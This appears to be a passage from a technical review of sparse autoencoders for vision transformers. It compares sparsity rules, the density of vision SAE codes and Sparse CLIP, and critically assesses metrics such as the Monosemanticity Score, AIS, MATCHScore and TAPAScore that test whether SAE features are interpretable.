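$$z_k = \begin{cases} a_k & \text{if } a_k > \theta_k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) describes the advantage as separating the decision about whether a feature is active from the estimate of its strength. The training penalty is the number of active features. To get around the missing gradient, *Jumping Ahead* (2024), which introduced these SAEs, uses an artificial one, under which only scores within a narrow band around a threshold change that threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, the cat picture gives cat 1 and car 0. No cat threshold works for the cat on grass, however, because it would have to be below 0.20 to let the real cat through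 and at least 0.28 to block the false cat score that a car produces. Gated SAEs make the same separation with two sets of encoder weights, one to switch features on and one to measure their strength.

Matching pursuit SAEs (MP-SAEs) choose features one at a time. The encoder picks the direction that best matches the activation vector, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder for a fixed number of steps. In the cat-on-grass example, the first step gives cat a score of only 0.20. Subtracting cat's contribution raises the grass score from 0.20 to 0.36, and subtracting grass's contribution then raises the cat score again. Each feature's total climbs towards 1, reaching 0.87 for cat and 0.89 for grass after ten steps.

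| Rule | Cat alone (true strength: cat 1) | Cat on grass (true strengths: cat 1, grass 1) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, bias −0.28 | cat 0.72 | nothing |
| TopK, $k = 1$ | cat 1 | cat or grass 0.20 (a tie) |
| TopK, $k = 2$ | cat 1, car 0.28 | cat 0.20, grass 0.20 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.3 | cat 1 | nothing |
| Matching pursuit, 10 steps | cat 1 | cat 0.87, grass 0.89 |

Matching pursuit does best here because it can revise a strength after it has accounted for an overlapping feature. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a similar advantage in small experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where MP-SAEs handled overlapping directions that limited single-pass SAEs. But matching pursuit never reconsiders the order in which it picked features, so an early mistake can persist. If it accepted negative matches, the first feature it picked for the cat on grass would be car, at −0.52.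 *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), which proposes MP-SAEs for concepts arranged in hierarchies, warns that they may suit flat or entangled concepts poorly and does not present them as a generally better design.

Matryoshka SAEs, named after the nested dolls, change the loss and can keep any of these rules. They reconstruct the activations using only the first few hundred features, for example, then only the first few thousand, and so on up to the full dictionary. Training minimizes the sum of the errors at every size. This should place broad features early in the dictionary and more detailed ones later.

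### Tokens, layers and dictionary size

In a vision transformer, researchers also have to choose between the class token and patch tokens. Patch tokens show where a feature appears in the picture and supply far more training data. A model that cuts each picture into 49 patches gets about 59 million patches from ImageNet's 1.2 million training pictures. To get one value per feature for a whole picture, Chiaburu and colleagues take the feature's highest coefficient over all patches, so a feature counts as present if it fires on any patch.

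The choice of layer matters most for the class token, which starts as the same vector for every image and picks up information about the image as it passes through the layers. An SAE trained on an early layer therefore has little to encode. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the class token in every layer of DINOv2 and saw little feature activity in the early layers.

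In *Prisma*, an open-source toolkit for interpreting vision transformers, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on CLIP with 49,152 features for a layer of 768 neurons. When they trained ReLU versions on the class token, fewer than 5% of the features ever fired in the first four layers, compared with nearly all in the last two. In the third layer, about 1,250 features ever fired, and about 710 of them were active on the average picture, which is too many for each to stand for a rare concept.

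A feature that never fires is called dead, and it tends to stay dead because it receives no gradient. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features were dead in large SAEs without countermeasures. They reduced this by initializing the encoder as a copy of the decoder and adding an auxiliary loss, which trains the highest-scoring dead features to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. With both changes, only 7% of features were dead in a 16-million-feature SAE trained on GPT-4 activations.

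Dictionaries for vision models have been much smaller. Chiaburu and colleagues used 12,288 features, and Olson and colleagues used 8, 16 or 32 times as many features as neurons. A larger dictionary reconstructs activations better, but this is weak evidence that its features are real. As Gao and colleagues point out, an infinitely large dictionary could have a direction for every activation vector and rebuild each vector with one active feature, but it would reveal no structure. Dictionary size also affects how finely the SAE divides concepts, which is a separate problem from reconstruction.

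### Why vision SAEs are so dense

Joseph and colleagues found that SAEs on CLIP needed about 500 or more active features per patch to explain a share of variance comparable to that of language SAEs. SAEs on GPT-2 Small usually have 12 to 74 active features per token. Another researcher's SAE on the image encoder of Kandinsky, an image generator, had 122,631 active features on the class token.

They suggest four explanations:

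- Images may carry denser information than text.
- CLIP divides a picture into about 50 patches, while GPT-2 reads up to 1,024 tokens, so each patch may have to hold more. Dividing 500 by the ratio of 20 gives 25, which is within the language range.
- The class token has to describe a whole picture, so it may need more features than a patch does.
- Training methods designed for language may be poorly suited to vision.

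The division by 20 is only suggestive because it assumes that a picture and a 1,024-token text have the same amount of content. The figures from *Prisma* are stronger evidence for the fourth explanation. In the last layer of CLIP, the ReLU SAE on the class token used 386 features to explain 65% of the variance, while a TopK SAE explained 84% with 64 features. In the other layers, TopK with 64 features explained more variance than ReLU or came within one or two percentage points of it, although ReLU used between 314 and 935 features.

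Chiaburu and colleagues found a similar pattern for patch tokens in the final layers of DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer. About half of the 12,288 features in their ReLU SAEs were active on each patch. MP-SAEs used at most 100 and still reached explained variances of 0.89 to 0.99, compared with 0.93 to 0.99 for ReLU. Much of the reported density therefore comes from the sparsity rule and from very small penalties, which in *Prisma* went as low as $\lambda = 10^{-12}$. These don't account for all of it, however. When Joseph and colleagues used a much larger penalty on the patches of one late layer, L0 fell to 89, but explained variance was only 72%, compared with 99% in the neighbouring layers. They also report that their TopK SAEs with 64 or 128 active features still contained polysemantic features, and suspect that $k$ was too low.

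Dense codes weaken the argument for SAEs. Several of the CLIP SAEs trained on all tokens had an L0 between 1,500 and 2,100 in a layer of 768 neurons. Any vector that a dictionary can rebuild needs at most 768 of its directions, so these codes use more directions than necessary. The theoretical results on recovering features from superposition assume far fewer active features than neurons, so they don't justify trusting codes this dense.

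### What the reconstruction leaves out

The difference between the activations and their reconstruction, $\varepsilon = h - \hat h$, is the part of the layer that the dictionary doesn't describe. A researcher who replaces neurons by features can treat it in two ways. Passing $\hat h$ to the later layers discards it, so the model under study is no longer quite the original one. The alternative is to change only the chosen coefficients and add the difference to the original activations,

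$$h' = h + \sum_{k \in S} (z'_k - z_k)\, d_k ,$$

where $S$ is the set of edited features and $z'_k$ are their new coefficients. Cunningham and colleagues edited their language models this way. The remainder then passes through untouched, along with anything it contains about the concept. If the ReLU SAE in the example removes cat from the cat picture, it subtracts 0.72 of the cat direction and leaves a cat readout of 0.28. In the picture of the cat on grass it subtracts nothing.

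Explained variance doesn't measure how much the variance left unexplained matters to the model, because later layers may depend heavily on a small part of the activations. Gao and colleagues got a fidelity score of 98.2% when they inserted their largest SAE into GPT-4, but the language-modelling loss was what they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The score was high because its baseline was a model with the whole layer set to zero, which almost any reconstruction would beat.

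Inserting an SAE's reconstruction into a vision model sometimes lowers the loss. Joseph and colleagues saw this in CLIP with the TopK SAEs on the class token. The effect grew towards the end of the network, and in the last layer the classification loss fell from 6.7622 to 6.7578. In DINO, the loss fell in five of the twelve layers, by at most 0.016 from about 1.885. The researchers suggest that the SAE removes noise, but consider the mechanism unclear.

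The CLIP result is hard to interpret for another reason. Guessing uniformly among ImageNet's 1,000 classes gives a loss of 6.908, so 6.762 is barely better than chance, even though CLIP classifies most ImageNet pictures correctly. The loss was probably computed without the scaling factor that CLIP normally applies to its similarity scores. If so, a reconstruction could lower the loss just by spreading the scores further apart, without classifying any more pictures correctly.

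The improvement also depends on which SAE is used. In the same last layer of CLIP, the ReLU SAE on the class token raised the loss to 6.7853. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that inserting one of the denser *Prisma* SAEs at this layer lowered CLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 68.8% to 67.5%.

The training images partly determine what information an SAE discards. Olson and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the coefficients of SAEs trained only on ImageNet. For DINOv2, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures was 83.8% with the SAE coefficients and 83.2% with the original activations. On paintings, cartoons and other renditions of the same classes, it was 66.3% with the coefficients and 75.2% with the activations. Part of this gap may come from the classifier, which had eight times as many inputs as the one using the original activations and was also trained on photographs.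 But training on photographs barely penalizes an SAE for dropping directions that matter mainly for drawings, and a researcher who studies only its features could miss them.

### Sparsity during training

An alternative is to make the vision model sparse from the start, so it needs no reconstruction. To train CLIP this way, Qin and colleagues widened its final projection, which produces the vectors CLIP uses to compare images with text, from 768 to 55,296 coordinates and put a ReLU after it. They used no decoder or explicit sparsity penalty. Earlier theoretical work had shown that this kind of training with non-negative outputs amounts to factorising a matrix into non-negative parts, which tends to produce sparse codes.

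In small trial runs, widening the projection improved accuracy only when combined with the ReLU. With the ReLU alone, the code became sparse gradually. Adding an L1 penalty or TopK made it sparse from the start of training and gave much lower accuracy. Capping the scaling factor on the similarity scores also made the code sparser, though the researchers can't fully explain why.

They then trained two large models on 2.2 billion image-text pairs. On average, about 365 coordinates (0.66%) were active in the first model and about 260 (0.47%) in the second.

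| Test | Dense CLIP | Sparse CLIP, 0.66% active | Sparse CLIP, 0.47% active |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 78.0 | 77.1 | 77.0 |
| Average of six general classification tests | 75.1 | 75.6 | 75.1 |
| Average of six fine-grained classification tests | 80.4 | 81.0 | 79.9 |
| Correct image ranked first for a caption | 45.5 | 43.7 | 41.8 |
| Correct caption ranked first for an image | 62.7 | 59.9 | 57.0 |

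Sparsity did little harm to classification, and the less sparse model did slightly better on average. Matching pictures with captions got worse, especially in the sparser model. Qin and colleagues suspect that a sparse code concentrates on the main subject of a picture, while captions often mention several subjects. An SAE has the same difficulty with the cat on grass, but here the missing features affect the model's own performance.

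Sparse CLIP claims three advantages over SAEs added after training: better accuracy, more interpretable features, and features that respond to the same concept in pictures and words. The third has the clearest support. Earlier SAEs on CLIP's shared space mostly found features that fired for only pictures or only words, whereas most Sparse CLIP features fired for both, as early as 1% of the way through training.

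The other two comparisons are less fair than they look. The SAEs came from a smaller CLIP model or from Kandinsky's encoder, so differences in interpretability could reflect the underlying models. The accuracy comparison sets a 1–2% loss in the small model against the results of a large model that the researchers trained from scratch. The wider projection also increases the image encoder's parameter count by 14%, and Qin and colleagues do not settle whether the gains come from sparsity or the extra parameters.

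Sparse CLIP has no remainder at its output because its features are the coordinates the model uses to compare pictures with text. The earlier layers are as dense as before and would still need an SAE. Sparse CLIP's features also don't explain the dense CLIP models already in use, since Qin and colleagues caution that findings from the sparse models don't carry over directly to them.

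## Measuring whether SAE features are less polysemantic than neurons

An SAE's training loss doesn't measure meaning, so researchers have to check separately whether its features have fewer meanings than neurons do. They compare the pictures that activate a unit (a neuron or an SAE feature), test whether a written description predicts when the unit fires, or match its activations to labels people gave the pictures. In the few direct comparisons, SAE features usually score better than neurons. But part of that advantage probably comes from how the scores treat sparse units, and the scores often disagree with one another.

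### Similarity of the activating pictures

A monosemantic unit should respond most to pictures that resemble one another. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, turned this idea into the Monosemanticity Score (MS). They first rescale the unit's values so that its lowest value on any picture is 0 and its highest is 1. A separate image encoder, usually DINOv2, then measures the similarity $s_{nm}$ of every two pictures as a cosine. If $\tilde a_n$ is the unit's rescaled value on picture $n$, the score is the average similarity of all pairs, weighted by how strongly the unit responds to both pictures:

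$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m} .$$

The formula in the paper divides by the number of pairs, $N(N-1)$, instead of the total weight. This is probably a slip, because with that divisor a feature that fires on 1% of the pictures could score at most 0.0001, yet Pach and colleagues report scores of up to 1.00.

They trained SAEs on CLIP's class token with about 20 active features per picture. These are their scores for Matryoshka SAEs on CLIP's final output, with DINOv2 as the judge:

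| Units | Number of units | Mean MS | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 768 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| SAE features, same width | 768 | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| SAE features, 4 times as many | 3,072 | 0.23 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| SAE features, 16 times as many | 12,288 | 0.19 | 0.91 | −0.07 |
| SAE features, 64 times as many | 49,152 | 0.13 | 1.00 | −0.12 |

About 90% of the features scored higher than the neurons even when the SAE had no more features than the layer had neurons, so the improvement doesn't require extra width. Widening the SAE first raised the mean score and then lowered it, although the number of high-scoring features kept growing. The perfect score in the widest SAE is weaker evidence than it seems, because that SAE has almost as many features as ImageNet has validation images (50,000), and a feature that fires only on two near-identical photographs would score 1.00.

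Stricter sparsity also raised the scores but made reconstruction worse. With 50 active features, the mean score was 0.07 and the SAE explained 75% of the variance. With 20, the mean rose to 0.16 and the explained variance fell to 67%. With one, they were 0.37 and 31%.

#### The user study

To check the score against human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people the 16 pictures that most strongly activated each of two units and asked which set looked more similar and more focused on one thing. Three people answered each of 1,000 questions, and the majority agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 55.7%, close to guessing, when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and 93.5% when they differed by more than 0.8 (an appendix table gives 100% for these 63 pairs). SAE features score 0.12 to 0.22 higher than neurons on average, and for gaps of about that size, people agreed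 with the score on only 66% to 71% of the pairs.

The study supports MS as a measure of how alike pictures look when they activate a unit most strongly. The study doesn't cover the unit's weaker responses, because people saw only the top 16 pictures.

#### Why every neuron gets the same score

The neurons' scores are suspiciously uniform, with a mean of 0.0135 and a standard deviation of 0.0002, which would mean that every neuron in the layer is about equally polysemantic. This is probably because the neurons take both negative and positive values, while SAE features are zero on most pictures. After rescaling, an ordinary picture lands near the middle of a neuron's scale and gets substantial weight, so the score is close to the average similarity of two random pictures.

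Suppose 1% of the pictures show cats, any two cat pictures have a similarity of 0.8, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.01. A selective unit has the value 1 for cats and 0 for everything else. A second unit has the value 1 for cats and 0.5 for everything else, except for one picture with the value 0, which sets the bottom of the unit's scale.

| Unit | MS, divided by total weight | MS, divided by number of pairs |
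|---|---|---|
| Cats 1, other pictures 0 | 0.80 | 0.00008 |
| Cats 1, other pictures 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0026 |

Both units single out cats, but the first unit's score is 80 times as high. Setting the second unit's values below 0.9 to zero would raise its score to 0.80 without any SAE. So the gap between neurons and SAE features probably comes partly from the SAE setting small values to zero and partly from its new directions. Scoring neurons after thresholding them would separate the two effects.

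#### Broad concepts and duplicate features

MS is also lower for features that represent broad concepts, even when those features are monosemantic. A feature that responds to all animals has one meaning, but the images that activate it look less alike than those that activate a feature for koalas. When Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE on photographs of plants and animals, the three features in its first group, which should be the broadest, had a mean MS of 0.06, compared with 0.24 for features in the last group.

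Features could score well while repeating the same few concepts, so Pach and colleagues also took the 16 pictures that most strongly activate each feature in an SAE with 12,288 features and compared them for every pair of features. About 16,000 of the 75 million pairs had at least one picture in common, and only 20 overlapped by more than half, so near-duplicates are rare. But sets of 16 pictures drawn at random from ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures would produce about 15,000 overlapping pairs, so the low count doesn't show that the features represent different concepts. For example, ten features could all respond to parrots and each have different parrot pictures in its top 16.

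### Predicting activity from a description

Similar pictures do not reveal which shared property a unit responds to. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a test for language models. One model explains what a neuron responds to, and a model then has to predict the neuron's activity from that explanation. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted this autointerpretability score (AIS) to vision in five steps:

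1. Train an SAE on patch tokens and record its coefficients.
2. Divide each picture into a 4×4 grid and have LLaVA 1.5 describe the textures, shapes and colours in each cell.
3. Find the ten pictures that activate a feature most. Give a language model, Gemma, the captions for five of them along with the feature's activity in each cell on a scale from 0 to 10, and ask for the common concept.
4. Give Gemma this explanation and the captions for the other five pictures and five random ones, and ask it to predict the activity in each cell.
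5. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activity over the 160 cells. This correlation is the feature's AIS.

Each SAE's score is an average over the 200 features with the highest mean activity among those that fired often enough. These features may not be typical of the SAE's other 12,000.

A feature can have a high AIS and still respond to several things. Gemma explained one feature from a dataset of bird photographs as a response to green vegetation, and the feature's AIS was 0.76. But a patch that LLaVA described as blue sky with white clouds had an activity of 6, the same as a patch showing a leaf, and two patches of feathers had an activity of 3. This can happen because AIS is a correlation, which can be high as long as activity is generally greater where the explanation applies.

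#### Checks with people and shuffled captions

Chiaburu and colleagues gave people the same task for two features, one that responds to tree branches and one that responds to water. The participants saw pictures instead of captions and used a three-point scale. Sixteen people remained after those with vague or missing explanations were excluded. Over 14 pictures, Gemma's scores and the participants' scores had a correlation of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). In six other pictures the feature was inactive everywhere, which makes a correlation impossible to compute, and Gemma correctly predicted no activity in four of them.

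Gemma did better than the average participant on both features, with 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water. The correlation of 0.62 is across pictures, so it indicates that Gemma and people tended to find the same pictures easy or hard. The study tested only two features, both easy to name, so it can't establish that AIS would rank features as people would.

As a control, Chiaburu and colleagues assigned each feature's captions to the wrong patches. The mean AIS fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the score depends on what the captions contain. The score also depends on the language model. For the same SAE, the mean was 0.20 with the smallest version of Gemma and 0.35 with the 12-billion-parameter version.

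#### Results for SAEs and neurons

Chiaburu and colleagues trained three designs of SAE on each of nine combinations of image encoder and dataset:

| SAE design | Share of features active on a patch | Lowest and highest mean AIS |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | about 50% | 0.15–0.35 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.02–0.16 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.28–0.43 |

The matching-pursuit SAEs, by far the sparsest, did better than the ReLU SAEs in six of the nine combinations. But sparsity alone doesn't explain the ranking, because the TopK SAEs were also sparser than the ReLU SAEs and did worst in all nine.

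The ReLU SAEs are so dense that their low scores are weak evidence against sparse features in general. The directions in their decoder dictionaries may also have barely moved from their random starting points during training. On all three datasets, the largest overlap between any two directions was 0.3146 for DINOv2 and 0.2111 for both SigLIP and a standard vision transformer. Dictionaries that had learned from different activations would be unlikely to agree to four decimal places, and random directions would give similar values, about 0.29 and 0.20. Even so, the encoder could still have learned something useful.

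Chiaburu and colleagues compared these same ReLU SAEs with neurons, using DINOv2 and the bird photographs. In the final layer, the mean AIS was 0.35 for SAE features and 0.28 for neurons. The features also scored higher in three earlier layers, by 0.002 to 0.12, but the neuron averages there leave out 127 to 181 neurons whose AIS was undefined. The final layer gives the fairest comparison, and the difference there is modest.

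MS gave the opposite ranking, with 0.060 for the final-layer neurons and 0.050 for the features, probably because Chiaburu and colleagues divided by the number of pairs. With that divisor, the selective cat unit in the example above scores far below the unit that is half active on everything. Their MS values, which range from 0.0004 to 0.106, are therefore not comparable with those of Pach and colleagues. A low value may mean only that a feature rarely fires, and the matching-pursuit SAEs had the lowest MS in all nine combinations.

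#### Metrics that do not correlate

Across the 27 SAEs, Chiaburu and colleagues compared MS and AIS with five other measures:

- explained variance;
- the share of features active at once;
- coherence, the largest overlap between two dictionary directions;
- connectivity, the share of feature pairs that are ever active in the same picture;
- an out-of-distribution score, which is higher when dictionary directions lie far from any real activation.

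Only three of the 21 pairs had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and two of these had the opposite sign from what the researchers expected. For example, sparser SAEs had dictionary directions that overlapped more, but under the linear representation hypothesis, the code should be sparse and the directions nearly orthogonal. MS and AIS did not correlate with each other.

Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single metric of this kind can verify that SAE features are interpretable. This is reasonable, but the correlations support it only weakly. The 27 SAEs have only three levels of sparsity, one for each design, so any correlation with sparsity is a comparison of three designs. One of these designs may have kept nearly random dictionaries. The correlations with MS might also change if the score were divided by the total weight.

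A low AIS can also come from the grid or the captions. Each grid cell covers 16 of DINOv2's patches, and averaging over them can hide a response to a small detail. If LLaVA describes a cell wrongly or too generally, Gemma cannot identify even a very specific feature. Most of the common terms in Gemma's explanations were generic. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of a low score comes from the feature and how much from errors in the pipeline.

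### Matching features to human labels

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used pictures that people had already labelled, so they needed neither captions nor a second encoder. Their datasets were CUB, which has bird photographs with 312 attributes such as bill shape and breast pattern, and COCO, which has everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features on the class tokens of CLIP and DINOv2, and most designs had 32 features active at a time.

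A feature counts as on for a picture if its coefficient is above zero. Its agreement with an attribute is the F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{pictures with the attribute where the feature is on}}{\text{pictures where the feature is on} + \text{pictures with the attribute}} .$$

#### Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit

An SAE may divide one concept among several features, so scoring only the best-matching feature can understate how well the SAE represents that concept. Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP) therefore searches for a small group of features that together cover an attribute.

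Suppose six of ten pictures contain a cat. Feature A is on for four of them, feature B for three of those same four, and feature C for the other two. None of the features is on for a picture without a cat. Their F1 scores are 0.80, 0.67 and 0.50. Combining the two best features, A and B, doesn't improve on A alone, because B is on only for pictures where A is already on. FBMP picks A, removes its four pictures from the target and searches again. C fits the remaining two pictures perfectly, and the group of A and C, which is on whenever either feature is on, has an F1 of 1.

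The search stops when another feature no longer improves the group's F1 or when the group reaches its maximum size, normally three. Klotz and colleagues recommend choosing each feature by $F_{0.5}$, a variant of F1 that gives more weight to avoiding false alarms, because other features in the group can catch what one feature misses. The average F1 over all attributes is the MATCHScore. A larger dictionary is more likely to match attributes by chance, so they subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size when comparing dictionaries.

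FBMP matched attributes better than single features did for every SAE design. When Klotz and colleagues allowed groups of up to 20 features on CUB, half the attributes needed no more than five, and very few needed more than ten. A single feature can also belong to several groups. This overlap may be a sign of polysemanticity, but a feature for "yellow" could reasonably help represent yellow heads, crowns and throats.

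#### Changing one attribute at a time

A feature can match a label because it responds to something that usually appears with what the label names. In one SAE, the four pictures that most strongly activated the best match for "sports ball" were tennis scenes, one of which had no visible ball. To detect such cases, Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to create pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute. In synCUB, a bird's breast might change from solid to spotted while its pose and the background stay the same. In synCOCO, one kind of object is removed from a scene.

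Let $g_a(x)$ be 1 if any feature in the group for attribute $a$ is on for picture $x$, and 0 otherwise. If an edit turns $x$ into $\hat x$ by adding attribute $a$ and removing attribute $b$, the Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score (TAPAScore) is

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \overline{g_a(\hat x) - g_a(x)} \; - \; \overline{g_b(\hat x) - g_b(x)} ,$$

where the bars stand for averages over all pairs. A perfect score is 2 on synCUB and 1 on synCOCO, where edits only remove things. Features that respond to tennis courts would do badly here, because the court remains after the ball has gone.

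The test depends on clean edits. Klotz and colleagues kept 2,933 of 3,063 pairs for synCUB, but they manually reviewed only the pairs an automatic classifier flagged. In a blind check of 150 unflagged pairs, they rejected about one in ten. For synCOCO, they reviewed every pair and kept 2,534 of the 9,000 generated.

#### Comparison with untrained SAEs

Klotz and colleagues tested whether each metric could distinguish trained SAEs from an untrained TopK SAE and from random activations. TAPAScore fell to nearly zero for both controls on both datasets, and MATCHScore clearly dropped. MS, averaged over all features, hardly changed. CKNNA, which measures how well a code preserves which pictures are close neighbours, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

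An untrained TopK SAE is just as sparse as a trained one, so the MS result is consistent with sparsity alone producing much of that score. Another possible explanation is that Klotz and colleagues divided by the number of pairs, as in the published formula, which would make every sparse code score near zero and the comparison uninformative.

Klotz and colleagues also checked whether an edit disturbed the groups for attributes it was not meant to change. This happened for 12% of those attributes on synCOCO and 21% on synCUB. They consider these rates low, but 21% is a substantial side effect for an edit meant to change only one attribute of a bird.

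#### Dictionary size

On CLIP, larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edits. This conflict was clearest for the TopK SAEs on CUB, whose match with the labels improved up to 2,048 features while their TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO, matching improved with size for every design and levelled off around 512 to 1,024 features. TAPAScore then declined for three of the four designs, though for JumpReLU only at 4,096 features. Matryoshka SAEs reached their best TAPAScore at 2,048 features, but their scores were lower overall. With DINOv2 the declines were milder, and on synCUB the Matryoshka SAEs did best at the largest sizes.

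Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionaries, but a shortage of training data could explain part of the decline on CUB. CUB has about 6,000 training photographs, and each supplies one class token, so a dictionary of 4,096 features has fewer than two training examples per feature. Larger BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs were also worse at reconstructing unseen CUB pictures, which Klotz and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Overfitting explains the COCO results less well, because reconstruction there kept improving while TAPAScore fell. The "moderate" dictionaries are also unusually small. CLIP's layer has at least 768 neurons, so a dictionary of 256 or 512 features could not separate more model features than there are neurons.

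None of these experiments compares SAE features with neurons. Counting a unit as on whenever its value is positive works for features that are usually zero, but a typical residual-stream neuron would then count as on for a large share of all pictures. The useful comparison is with the linear classifiers that Klotz and colleagues trained, one for each attribute, which predicted the labels much better than any group of SAE features did. CLIP's activations therefore contain information about these attributes that the SAEs do not isolate in a few features.

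### Why the scores disagree

The water feature in the user study of Chiaburu and colleagues is a good test case because people could name it and Gemma could predict it well. Its AIS is high because the SAE and the captions both describe separate parts of the picture, so a patch of water counts even when a bird fills most of the frame. MS compares whole pictures, and DINOv2 may represent a duck and a gull on similar water quite differently, which would lower the feature's MS. Pach and colleagues trained their SAEs on the class token, so each feature already describes a whole picture and this problem is smaller.

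The scores also depend on which model measures the similarity between images. When Pach and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with a smaller CLIP model, the mean score for neurons rose from 0.01 to 0.48, while the means for the SAEs on the larger CLIP model were between 0.52 and 0.63. The SAE features still scored higher, but by a smaller margin, because the smaller CLIP model gives even unrelated pictures a fairly high similarity. The two models could also give different scores to a feature that responds to both photographs and drawings of the same animal, because only CLIP learned from captions. In the user study, people's judgments matched both models' scores about equally often.

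The method of Klotz and colleagues would miss the water feature, because CUB's attributes describe only birds. FBMP might match it to an attribute that is common among water birds, but the edited pictures would then reveal the error, since the water stays the same when the bird changes. Labels can also be narrower than a feature with a single meaning. For the features that best matched "orange upperparts", three of the four pictures that activated them most strongly showed birds with orange *underparts*, so the features probably respond to orange plumage anywhere on the body. The score counts those three birds as false positives, although a person could easily say what the features have in common.

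## Choosing which features to use for a task

On each picture, an SAE's sparsity rule leaves perhaps 20 or 30 features active and sets the rest to zero. The rule uses no information about particular concepts, so a researcher who wants to remove gender from a face encoder, or to learn how a classifier recognises waterbirds, still has to choose which of tens of thousands of features stand for that concept across many pictures.

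The SAE's selection of active features still limits which ones the researcher can use. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of robot-control models that take pictures and instructions as input, points out that under TopK, a feature with a high average coefficient can still be missing from the 64 features active on a given input. A few very strong responses are enough to raise the average. Removing the feature changes nothing on inputs where it is already off.

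### Naming features

Researchers usually name a feature from the pictures that activate it most. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), for example, uses the concept that appears most often in those pictures. This can produce the wrong name because the pictures share more than one thing. If a feature responds to branches, the pictures that activate it most may all contain birds too, and an observer could mistake it for a bird feature.

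Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, name features from their effects instead. They give a vision-language model a plain white image and add the feature's decoder direction to every patch token in the image encoder,

$$h'_p = h_p + \alpha\, d_k ,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The language model then describes what it finds in the image. They also tried a hybrid, which shows the language model the feature's five strongest pictures and adds the direction while the encoder processes them.

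Each description was scored by how often a picture that an image generator drew from it activated the feature more than a random photograph did. For an SAE with 8,192 features in the middle of Gemma 3's image encoder, this happened 68% of the time for descriptions based on steering alone, 72% to 79% for those based only on the pictures that activate the feature most strongly, and 79% to 84% for those from the hybrid method. The ranges reflect two ways of marking where the feature is active, by masking the other patches or by overlaying a heatmap.

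Steering alone is less accurate on average, but it avoids some mistakes such as describing a bird when the feature responds to a branch. Among the 300 features on which the two methods differed most, the heatmap version described animals for 125 features that steering alone described as background. Masking the inactive patches reduced this to 23, so much of the problem comes from showing the language model the rest of the image. These 300 features are extreme cases, and the rate for the whole dictionary is probably much lower.

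A language model can also describe things that aren't in an image. Without steering, the largest Gemma 3 model described the white image as a stylised bird in flight, although two smaller versions correctly called it white. Ferrando and colleagues therefore steered with random directions of the same length as a control. The resulting descriptions scored 44%, no better than chance, while those from real features scored 69% on the same test. CLIP similarity between the descriptions and the images that most activate the feature was 0.179 for random directions and 0.186 for real ones, so it barely distinguishes good descriptions from invented ones.

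### Rules for ranking features

Most studies rank features by a score, which spares researchers from having to read and trust thousands of feature descriptions. Let $z_k(x)$ be the coefficient of feature $k$ on image $x$, and let $\mu_k(c)$ be its average over the images of class $c$.

**Mean activation** ranks features by $\mu_k(c)$. Because it uses only images of the class, it doesn't distinguish a feature for waterbirds from a feature for birds in general.

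**Difference of means** ranks them by $\mu_k(c) - \mu_k(\neg c)$, where $\neg c$ stands for the other classes. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, uses a version from SAeUron, an earlier method for removing concepts from image generators. It compares each feature's share of the total activation:

$$\text{score}_k = \frac{\mu_k(c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(c)} - \frac{\mu_k(\neg c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(\neg c)} .$$

The division matters when one class activates the whole dictionary more strongly than the others do, because without it every feature would seem to prefer that class. Baker uses a segmentation model to find the object and averages only over patches inside it, so the background doesn't contribute.

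A difference between a feature's mean activations can come from very few pictures. One remedy is to drop features that fire on fewer than, say, 1% of pictures. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* instead divides the difference by the standard deviation and multiplies it by how often the feature fires, so rarer features get proportionally lower scores.

**Overlap scores** include the $F_1$ and $F_{0.5}$ that Klotz and colleagues used, and depend only on whether the feature is on. If it is on for $TP$ pictures of the class and $FP$ others, and off for $FN$ pictures of the class, then

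$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,TP}{(1+\beta^2)\,TP + \beta^2\,FN + FP} .$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, a false alarm costs four times as much as a miss.

A researcher can rank features by the absolute value of their weights in a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained to predict the class from all the feature coefficients. This method accounts for how features work together, but two features that duplicate each other may share the weight and both rank lower. A feature with small coefficients can also get a large weight merely because of its scale.

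**Text similarity** requires no labels. CLIP scores each picture against a prompt such as "a photo of a waterbird", and the method ranks features by how well their values correlate with those scores. If CLIP gives high scores to any picture of a lake, the method will rank lake features highly.

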